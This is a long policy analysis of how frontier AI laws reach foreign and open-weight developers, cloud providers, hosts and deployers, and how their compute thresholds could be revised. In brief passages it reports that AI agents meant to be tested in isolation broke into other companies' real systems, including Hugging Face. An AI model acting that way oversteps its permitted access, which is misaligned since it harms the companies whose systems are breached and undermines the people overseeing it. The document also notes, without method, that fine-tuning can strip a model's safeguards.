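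Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned both companies about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These two known recipients are American. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. One likely difficulty is that Article 2 excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents were supposed to be tested in isolation, but they ended up in other companies' real systems.

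Staffing is another constraint. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office is adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). If all 38 joined the 40, the total of 78 would be about half the 160 that Christoph cites as a recommended minimum for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

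### What gives a regulator leverage

Market access is probably the strongest lever against a company that sells its own hosted service. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Moonshot would lose subscribers if it were shut out of Europe, but a developer that earns nothing there would lose little. Withdrawal also cannot retrieve weights that others have already copied.

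Regulators can easily reach Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, and removing an app stops most casual users from finding it. But businesses usually connect to a model directly or through a cloud company, so app stores have little influence over the uses that worry frontier regulators most.

Governments can use purchasing to support a rule if they know what they are buying. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar concern that companies may be relying on Chinese models without realising it. An agency could ban DeepSeek by name and still buy office software that runs on a DeepSeek model.

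The committee compares the situation to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. Congress received a warning about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions. The comparison is a fair warning about dependence, but the remedy may be easier for AI, since a company can often switch models without replacing hardware.

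Rules are much easier to enforce against a foreign company that has local staff and offices. In December 2025 the Commission used a law on foreign subsidies to make an unannounced inspection of the Chinese retailer Temu in Ireland, which it could not have done if Temu had no office there. However, it has provisionally accused Temu of failing to hand over information about its IT systems and business records, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

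Cooperation with other regulators could fill some gaps. Christoph describes an international network for testing advanced AI whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. If one member tested an open-weight model properly, the others could use the results, and the Commission could cite them in a designation. China was not a founding member, so the network is less useful for learning about a Chinese laboratory's training runs or unreleased models.

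The developer's home regulator could learn much more, but it may have different priorities. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials are investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot because their users' data may have reached Anthropic. Alibaba, whose alleged distillation campaign was much larger, is not the focus. This suggests the officials care more about data leaving China than about the American complaint.

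A developer's home government can also prevent it from complying with foreign rules. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to block non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under such an order, an American developer might be unable to give a European evaluator access without breaking American law.

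### The competitive-handicap argument

If regulators can enforce a rule only against domestic developers, those developers bear costs that their foreign rivals avoid. The Trump administration has argued more broadly that regulation is an obstacle to winning the AI race with China. Its 2025 action plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and in December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

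The argument also applies to safety. Suppose a rule cuts accidents per unit of use by a fraction r at covered developers, but drives a fraction d of that use to uncovered models. Suppose also that uncovered models cause k times as many accidents per unit of use as covered ones did before the rule. Total accidents still fall if d is less than r ÷ (k − 1 + r). With r at 20% and k at 3, the rule increases total accidents once more than about 9% of use has moved. If uncovered models are no more dangerous than covered ones were before the rule, the rule helps however much use moves.

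Few customers are likely to leave American developers because of current US laws. CSIS notes that only the modest state bills passed, and that these mirror what leading companies already do. Writing a safety framework costs very little compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The House committee attributes the spread of Chinese models to their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Repealing the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect, would not change any of these.

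Chinese developers must follow filing rules at home, but this only partly answers the concern about foreign developers, because they can publish weights or serve users abroad without waiting for a filing.

The objection is stronger against heavier rules. If American developers had to delay every release by three months, they would lose nearly half of their roughly seven-month lead in general capability. An American start-up that publishes open weights would be especially likely to lose customers, who could switch to a free Chinese model in an afternoon. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping duties light until they can enforce them against foreign developers too, though that would leave the most capable models under weaker rules.

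### State-run developers

The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, and Article 2 exempts foreign ones only for police and judicial cooperation. A foreign government agency that commercially supplied a general-purpose model to Europeans would therefore have the same duties as a company. But a state laboratory that builds a model for its own army or intelligence service never places it on the market. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

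American state law offers even less recourse against foreign governments that develop models. New York and Illinois exclude government bodies from their definition of a developer. Foreign states are also generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity, and their property has further protection from seizure.

Private companies can do government work too. The House committee's report has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A model that Z.ai publishes for Europeans to download falls under the AI Act, but a version it built only for the military would not. Other governments have to rely on intelligence to find out about such a model, and can use diplomacy and chip export controls to slow its development.

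## Placing duties on deployers, hosts and compute providers

Regulators can often reach the companies between a foreign laboratory's model and the public, even when they cannot reach the laboratory itself. A cloud provider rents out chips for training. A fine-tuner adapts the finished model. A repository distributes the weights, an inference host runs them and sells access, and a deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. One company can do several of these jobs. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

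A duty on a deployer, host or compute provider makes sense only if the company can see the relevant facts and act on them. Several laws and proposals don't meet this condition, usually because they require a company to judge a model's capabilities when it has no way to measure them.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum compute the customer could use for training. For example, a customer that rents 33,000 Nvidia H100s for three months could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, though at realistic speeds the total would be closer to the American threshold of 10^26.

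The provider can also cut the customer off. But it usually can't see the customer's code, data or weights, so it may not know whether the chips are training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions. It doesn't know what the finished model can do. If the customer trains for three weeks with each of four providers and moves the saved model from one to the next, none of them sees more than a quarter of the work. Developers that train on their own chips have no provider to check them.

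SB 1047 mostly relied on information available to compute providers. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer who wanted enough computing to train a covered model, record the customer's payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. The bill defined a cluster as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so the 33,000 chips in the example would probably have been too few to qualify.

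In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in malicious hacking. "Knowledge" would have included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking.

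Providers can check identities, but the reporting duty required too much of them. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* says they would have had to determine for themselves whether a customer might be training such a model. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications. That seems sensible, since only the customer knows the answer. A customer could lie, but the false certification would then be evidence against it.

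The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed as not enacted in March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one supporting the AI-training reports and an older one supporting the identity checks. President Trump revoked the first in January 2025, but a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists the older order among the active measures. The department could probably revive the identity checks without new legislation as a result.

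The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, would require the department to write rules within 180 days. Under those rules, providers would verify foreign customers and alert intelligence agencies to those linked to certain foreign entities. Although the title refers to training AI models, the text sets no minimum amount of computing, so providers would have to check even a foreign student renting a single chip.

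Export controls have since produced a version of these checks. They restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that they did not clearly cover renting the same chips through the cloud. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the House took up a bill to settle the question. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress in July.

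The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the bill. Its rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

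Data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But the licence depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, so it could apply to a Chinese bank that trains no AI models and would not apply to an unknown American start-up training a frontier model.

One bill in Senator Mark Warner's legislative package of July 2026 would require data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site could hold about 18,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over five months. The disclosures would show officials where large training runs could take place, but not who was carrying them out. The package, as set out in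 the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), lists no customer checks for cloud providers.

### Fine-tuners and other modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's foundation model. This developer knows its own data and purpose, and can compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. If it has the weights, it can alter almost anything, including the safeguards. But it may know little about how the original developer trained the model or which dangers that developer found. If it works through an API, it may also be unable to repair a safeguard it has damaged.

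In the EU, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute also becomes a provider. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. One of the AI Act's recitals limits the new provider's duties to the modification, so the provider could add to the existing documentation instead of writing its own.

The one-third rule keeps the number of regulated companies small. According to Williams and colleagues, the AI Office has indicated that it expects the rule to cover very few modifiers. But compute is an even worse guide to risk for modifications than for original models. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For the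 model above, 1% would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the amount that triggers the EU rule.

Removing safeguards is also cheap and leaves most of the model's capabilities intact. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes unintentionally weakens a model's refusals.

Williams and colleagues would first place duties on the original developer. The developer could test how easily others might make its model dangerous, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and revoke access from those who misuse it. They concede that many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. They would therefore add a narrow rule for modifiers if modified models continued to cause harm.

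The proposed rule would apply to a modifier only if the frontier law already covered the original model and the modifier had either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that it had created an unacceptable risk. One such reason could be using a lot of compute, perhaps a tenth of the law's main threshold, so 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Covered modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had countered it.

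This is a better test than the one-third rule, because a company usually knows whether it has removed a safeguard on purpose. Criminals won't register, but a regulator could act against a business that openly sells an "uncensored" version of a powerful model. The first condition is the weakest part, because it carries over any mistake in the main law. If a compute threshold misses an efficient model, anyone who modifies that model is not covered either.

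### Repositories and inference hosts

A repository's operator can see who uploaded a model, which model the uploader says it was derived from, and how often people download it. The operator can ask for information before publication, restrict downloads and remove files, but cannot confirm how much compute was used to train a model, watch what people do with their copies or take those copies back. Testing every upload is unrealistic, since Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025.

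Takedown duties can work if the repository can recognise what it must remove. Williams and colleagues describe a British bill that would outlaw AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offence would make the file itself illegal, and police could tell a repository which file to remove. Under a duty to remove "dangerous" models, the repository would have to guess which ones qualify. Designation under the EU's Digital Services Act would also require a repository to assess risks, but it requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most people who use an open model never visit its repository.

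An inference host has much more control than a repository. It holds the weights, so it can test the model. It knows its paying customers and, if its contracts allow, can examine their requests, filter the answers, suspend accounts and stop serving the model. For an open-weight model, it can do much of what OpenAI or Anthropic does for its own models. But it cannot see how the developer trained the model or monitor copies that others run.

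Monitoring by hosts reduces users' privacy. Williams and colleagues warn that monitoring duties may encourage widespread surveillance, especially if companies have to store conversations for long periods. A host could screen requests automatically and keep only the suspicious ones, but it would then miss attacks made up of many harmless-looking requests.

The American frontier AI laws in force or due to start in January place no such duties on hosts. China imposes them indirectly by requiring a full filing from anyone who runs their own copy of a model for the public.

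Another of Warner's bills, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, might cover hosts by accident. It would require the "provider" of a frontier model to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The provider would also have to list the model in a public register. The bill covers models with dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to make them.

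However, the bill does not define "provider". If a foreign laboratory published its weights and an American company was the first to sell access to the model, that company could arguably be the provider. It could give the NSA the weights, but the 21 days would achieve little because everyone else could already download them.

The fine is at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" remains available without the agency's security guidance. A violator has seven days to comply by giving the NSA access and withdrawing the model from commerce, though a host could withdraw only its own service.

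King & Spalding think the bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the NSA bill and no action since its introduction on 21 July.

### Deployers

A deployer knows what task the model performs, who depends on the result and who has complained. It can have a person check important decisions, restrict what an agent is allowed to do, or switch to another model. A hospital, for example, might notice that a model misreads referral letters. But it cannot find out, and should not try to find out, whether the same model could help someone design a pathogen.

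Deployers can carry out most of the duties the EU AI Act gives them. In high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, a deployer must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The duties depend on the use, so a bank that uses an open-weight model for credit scoring can have heavy obligations, while a company that uses the same model in a recipe app has almost none.

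The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and legislators appear to have agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027. The August date still applied to separate transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. According to Settra (2026) in *The Framework Podcast*, the EU published guidelines on transparency only five days before that date.

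American states also regulate particular uses of AI, and three such laws took effect in January 2026. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, Texas prohibits deploying AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm or crime, and California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments for AI used in important decisions about people. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and appears to have replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect.

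All of these laws concern harm to particular people, which a deployer has some chance of noticing. They do little about the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address.

Warner's package would add federal duties for consumer AI agents, including a duty of loyalty to the user, and create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. His summary does not say whether the register would record which model each agent uses, information that Chinese applications already have to display.

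### One model, 40 hosts and 5,000 deployers

Suppose a laboratory with no office in Europe or the United States publishes the weights of a strong model. Forty companies host it, and 5,000 businesses use it through those hosts.

| Duty | Laboratory | 40 hosts | 5,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the training compute | Yes, if it cooperates | No | No |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Yes | The larger ones could | No |
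| Watch for misuse | Only on its own service | Yes, across their customers | Only among their own users |
| Stop supplying the model on order | Only on its own service | Yes | Yes, by switching models |
| Have people check important decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Report incidents | Those it learns of | Suspicious patterns of use | Harm to customers and staff |

The number of regulated companies matters most for duties that they would all perform in the same way. If a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs $200,000, testing by every deployer would cost $1 billion, and by every host $8 million. But companies that haven't modified the model all run the same weights, so a regulator would learn nearly as much from one good test as from 5,000. The hosts could split the cost of a single test at $5,000 each, or a public body could run it, as British and American officials did for Kimi K3.

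Hosts are also far easier to inspect. Ten inspectors who each made ten visits a year could visit all 40 hosts in about five months, but would need 50 years to visit every deployer.

A law could go further and cover only the largest hosts. Suppose the second-largest host handles half as much use as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The ten largest then handle 68% of hosted use. If a fifth of all use takes place on private machines, the ten largest hosts handle 55% of the total.

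Covering ten hosts could therefore prevent many accidents, but an attacker could use one of the other 30. A sensible compromise would be to require all 40 hosts to identify their customers, give the regulator a contact and stop serving a model when ordered to, and only the ten largest to test models and monitor for misuse.

### Small firms, local copies and shared blame

Even light duties add up when thousands of companies have them. If compliance cost each deployer $20,000 a year, the 5,000 in the example would spend $100 million in total, and a business with sales of $400,000 would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance. Williams and colleagues expect some small companies to leave the market under such rules, and others to ignore the rules because enforcement is unlikely.

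Exemptions can help if they use the right measure. Colorado's 2024 law excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties. Headcount would be a poor measure for hosts, because a firm of ten people can serve many customers. The number of tokens a host processes would be a better measure.

Deployers' inability to test models is easier to deal with, because a law can require them to check someone else's test results. Another bill in Warner's package would bar federal agencies from acquiring models that have not passed tests of whether they generate sexual abuse images. The agency would only have to confirm that the model had passed. A similar rule could cover hacking or biological weapons, once regulators agreed on a test.

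Local copies are a harder problem because no host runs them. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so most of its users would rely on a host, and duties on hosts would affect them. If someone rents those chips to run a private copy, the cloud provider sees only a modest order for computing. For a distilled model that fits on a laptop, the company running the repository is the last one with any control, and it loses that control once the model is downloaded. As small models improve, duties on hosts will cover less of the risk.

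Dividing duties among several companies can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a fine-tuner unknowingly weakens a safeguard, a host does not monitor its customers, and a deployer gives the resulting agent access to a payment system. If the agent steals money, each company can argue that another was better placed to prevent it. Contracts may settle who pays, but a company with better lawyers may use them to shift the loss to one that could not have stopped the theft.

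Drug regulation offers a partial answer. The US Food and Drug Administration deals with a drug's "sponsor", the firm that submits the application, which need not be the firm that discovered the drug (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI*, 2024). A frontier law could similarly make the first company to sell access to a foreign open-weight model responsible for testing and documenting it.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn that this kind of regulation depends on officials being able to identify and observe the firms, and perhaps on there being fairly few of them. Forty hosts might meet those conditions, but 5,000 deployers would not. Each host would also have a reason to let another sponsor the model first, unless later hosts had to share the cost. A sponsor still could not say how much compute the laboratory had used. If the law required that figure, hosts might have to drop the model even though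 anyone could still download its weights.

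## Writing rules whose scope can change

Designating developers or placing duties on hosts helps when a law's main test has missed particular developers. If the test keeps missing them, it has to change. In California only the legislature can change it, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without a new law.

### Who can change the test

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change takes effect only if the legislature adopts it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in early August 2026, and the department does not appear to have published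 a report since.

The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public input on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about training compute. It can still consider both events because it must assess recent evidence. But an ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for input. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 17-fold in that time. An urgent bill could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

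Earlier bills made it easier to change whom or what they covered. The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by annual regulation, with a board's approval. SB 53 at first let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. There was a reasonable case for removing it, because the same official would have decided whom the law covered and sued those who broke it.

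The review also has a narrow purpose. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should keep the definitions applying to models and developers "at the frontier". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a guard against scope creep as more models cross the threshold. The department could easily justify a higher threshold for that reason under the statute's wording, but it might struggle to justify covering a dangerous model eight months behind the leaders.

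Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or adjusts a law within limits the legislators have set. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold so far.

The times in the table below are rough estimates, except for the sunset clauses, which come from two American proposals.

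| Means of change | Who decides | Time needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual recommendation | Legislature | A year or more | Companies lobby against the change, or legislators ignore it |
| Agency rule in the United States | Regulator, after public comment | About a year | The regulator depends on the leading developers' expertise, or reaches too far |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 6 to 12 months | A change aimed at a few models affects every provider |
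| Sunset clause | Legislature, on a fixed date | Three or nine years | The law lapses during a political deadlock |
| Automatic formula | Whoever wrote the formula | None | The formula's assumptions turn out to be wrong |

An automatic formula is the fastest way to change a rule's scope and leaves the least room for lobbying after the law passes, but it is hard to get right. Suppose a law lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP each year to keep pace with efficiency gains. After two years, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 if the drafters had assumed a threefold annual gain, or 1.2 × 10^24 if they had assumed a ninefold one. Current estimates of efficiency are too uncertain to rule out either rate, so someone would still need discretion to correct the formula.

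*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's federal proposal, warns that a body with discretion to update its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party it deals with. For frontier AI, that party is usually a leading developer. Khan therefore wants binding changes to go through the normal American process, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons.

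A legislature could also limit a regulator's power to change the threshold in advance. It might let the regulator set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, but require it to publish its evidence. Any change would expire after 18 months unless the legislature confirmed it, and courts could hear challenges in the meantime. These limits matter for exemptions too, since a regulator that can lower the threshold to cover a critic can usually also exempt an ally by raising it.

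### Anthropic's proposal and its rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

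Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. Anthropic wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on the agency's discretion, but does not say whether the agency could change the criteria itself. It also says that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, so a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

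The proposal's coverage is clearly better than that of the state laws. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and its research-spending test brings in start-ups with no revenue. Counting only AI revenue excludes an oil company that trains one large model as a side project. The proposal would also cover more of Anthropic's own models. David Sacks has objected that a threshold of 10^25 could raise costs, though the second condition would exempt most small companies.

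It would still miss some of the models that make the present laws look outdated, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It would cover their developers only if they had trained a larger model and met one of the financial tests.

OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law that overrides them. In it, OpenAI promises not to lock in today's industry structure but, as Khan points out, never defines the threshold. That threshold and who pays for compliance would determine whether the law protects start-ups or established companies. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier.

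The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released the same week, has two tiers based on revenue. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents if its revenue is above $50 million. If its revenue is above $500 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor at least twice a year. Many observers doubt that the draft will pass.

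The draft's transparency and audit duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Because large developers would have a year to write their first framework, that duty might apply for only two years. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a nine-year limit. Its plan covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

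Like Anthropic, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, supports a research-spending test. It welcomed California's expert report of November 2026 and agreed that a company that invests heavily in AI research should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several measures of size. A company meets the size test if it satisfies any two of four conditions: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, annual AI research spending above $500 million, or annual AI revenue above $500 million. This is harder to avoid than a single test, because a start-up with no sales usually has investors and could still qualify through its valuation and the money it has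 raised. But the company must also do its main frontier research in California or have at least 100 people working on frontier AI there, so the act would not cover most foreign developers.

### The five invented cases again

The table below applies these designs to the five cases used earlier to compare the American and European laws, with a few added assumptions. The foreign lab earns $100 million a year and spends $300 million on research, and the state institute has a research budget of $400 million. All the developers trained their models within the past year. The federal draft uses the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the federal proposals treat a public institute like any other developer.

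The last two columns show a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run. The largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP now and 4.1 times as large a year later, the growth rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for the world's AI compute.

| Case | State laws | Anthropic's proposal | Great American AI Act draft | ARI's proposal | Relative threshold, now | Relative threshold, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
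| Large lab, 3 × 10^26 | Full duties | In | Full duties | In | In | In |
| The lab's newer, better model, 6 × 10^25 | Model out | In | Model out | Model out | In | Out |
| Start-up without revenue, 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | In | Out | In | In | Out |
| Foreign lab, open weights, 2 × 10^25 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| State institute, 1.5 × 10^26 | Out, or basic duties in California | Out | Out | In, narrowly | In | Out |

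The federal draft would cover fewer developers than the state laws do. The start-up would lose its basic duties because it has no revenue. The states might be unable to restore those duties, because the draft would also block certain state laws on AI development for three years.

ARI's proposal covers the institute because a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $105 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, just above the minimum. A small fall in the price of computing would mean the institute was no longer covered.

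None of these American designs covers the foreign lab. Anthropic's criteria would cover it if its research spending rose above $1 billion, but an American regulator would have trouble proving that it had.

The table has no column for a capability threshold because compute and spending don't show what a model can do. Such a threshold would cover the large lab's newer model whenever it covered the older one, since the newer model is more capable. It might also cover the foreign lab's model, which officials could test without the lab's help. A capability threshold could probably start with hacking, where testing is fairly advanced. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better AI systems).

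### A threshold that follows the leader

The main attraction of a relative threshold is a steady workload, since Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models close to the largest run to stay about the same each year.

Under a relative threshold, a model can fall outside the law without becoming any safer. The large lab's newer model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the current threshold of 5 × 10^25. If the largest run keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the model will fall below the threshold in less than two months. Even a model as large as the leader's would fall below it after about 20 months. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's network before the threshold rose could still do so afterwards. A single developer could also exempt many of its rivals at once with one enormous training run.

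It may sometimes be right to exempt an older model from the rules. For example, its hacking ability matters less if software companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But the size of another developer's training run is no evidence that the older model's abilities matter less. A relative threshold is therefore better for choosing which models get the most demanding review. Incident reporting and security duties could continue until tests showed that a model's dangerous abilities no longer mattered.

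The EU's law has a milder version of this problem. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a provider could argue that an older model no longer qualifies. That argument is harder to win because the law also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

A law can combine the designs by setting tiers of duties. It might require a short confidential report above 10^24 FLOP, incident reporting and a test for dangerous capabilities above 10^25, and a safety framework and audits from companies that meet Anthropic's criteria. The foreign lab would then have some duties, at least on paper. Smaller steps between tiers also give developers less reason to stop just below a threshold. But regulators would have more developers to supervise.

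### Matching responses to failures

If many more developers qualify, lowering the threshold makes the problem worse. The regulator can instead reserve the heaviest duties for developers near the frontier, or find more examiners. ARI expects government to turn to private verifiers more because of the volume of work than because of any lack of expertise. Under its plan, government officials would carry out all examinations at first, and accredited private organisations would join them once enough existed.

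If only one or two capable models fall below the threshold, designating them is quicker than lowering it and burdens fewer other companies. If efficient training has become common, a lower threshold helps for a while, but capable models will fall below it again as methods improve. A research-spending test should keep working longer for rich companies, and a capability threshold would be better still for dangers that officials can measure.

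Changing the definition does little about foreign entrants that ignore it. Duties on hosts and conditions on market access are more useful against them. Once open weights are in wide use, duties on hosts still help but don't reach private copies, so defences matter most. Anthropic recommends spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the capability comes from, and notes that these defences take years to build.

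Officials may face several of these failures at once. In late 2026, for example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had open weights, came from a foreign developer and was probably below every compute threshold in force, so no single amendment would deal with it.

### Ordering the responses

Planners in other fields have a method for choosing when to start each response. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets it out using the example of Dutch water management. A dyke may be high enough today but too low once the sea rises by a certain amount. Planners estimate the conditions in which each measure would stop working, then map the measures that could replace it. They start preparing a replacement early enough to finish before it is needed, and avoid early steps that would rule out useful later ones.

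The trigger formula used earlier can do the same for AI by giving each response its own starting score. If the danger level is again 165 points on Epoch AI's index and scores again rise 14 points a year, a response that takes T years must start when the score reaches 165 − 14T points.

| Response | Assumed lead time | Score at which to start | When an uncovered developer reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
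| Test and designate one open-weight model | 3 months | 161.5 | Not by September 2026 |
| Change a threshold by agency rule or delegated act | 9 months | 154.5 | By July 2026 |
| Pass a new California statute | 19 months | 142.8 | By July 2025 |
| Build better defences | 3 years | 123 | By May 2024 |

The 165-point danger level is invented, and three months for designation is optimistic, since iPadOS took nearly eight months. The order of the responses is more reliable than their dates. Officials should begin with the slowest responses, even though these will take effect last.

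On these figures, California would have needed to start its next amendment before it finished passing SB 53. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, so an uncovered developer would reach 165 around February 2027. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect almost a year later.

Analysis is not the main cause of the delay. Governor Newsom ordered a review on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the experts' recommendations appeared on 18 November. AVERI urged the governor to call a special session of the legislature or use existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January and to adjust the rules further as evidence comes in.

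If California amends SB 53 only by setting a new threshold number, it would need to amend the law again in a few years. A better bill would add the research-spending test, require short reports from developers below the main threshold, and give a regulator limited power to designate models and adjust the compute figure. The next correction could then take months. The same bill could include duties on hosts that begin only when an agreed measurement, such as the hacking ability of open-weight models, reaches a set level.

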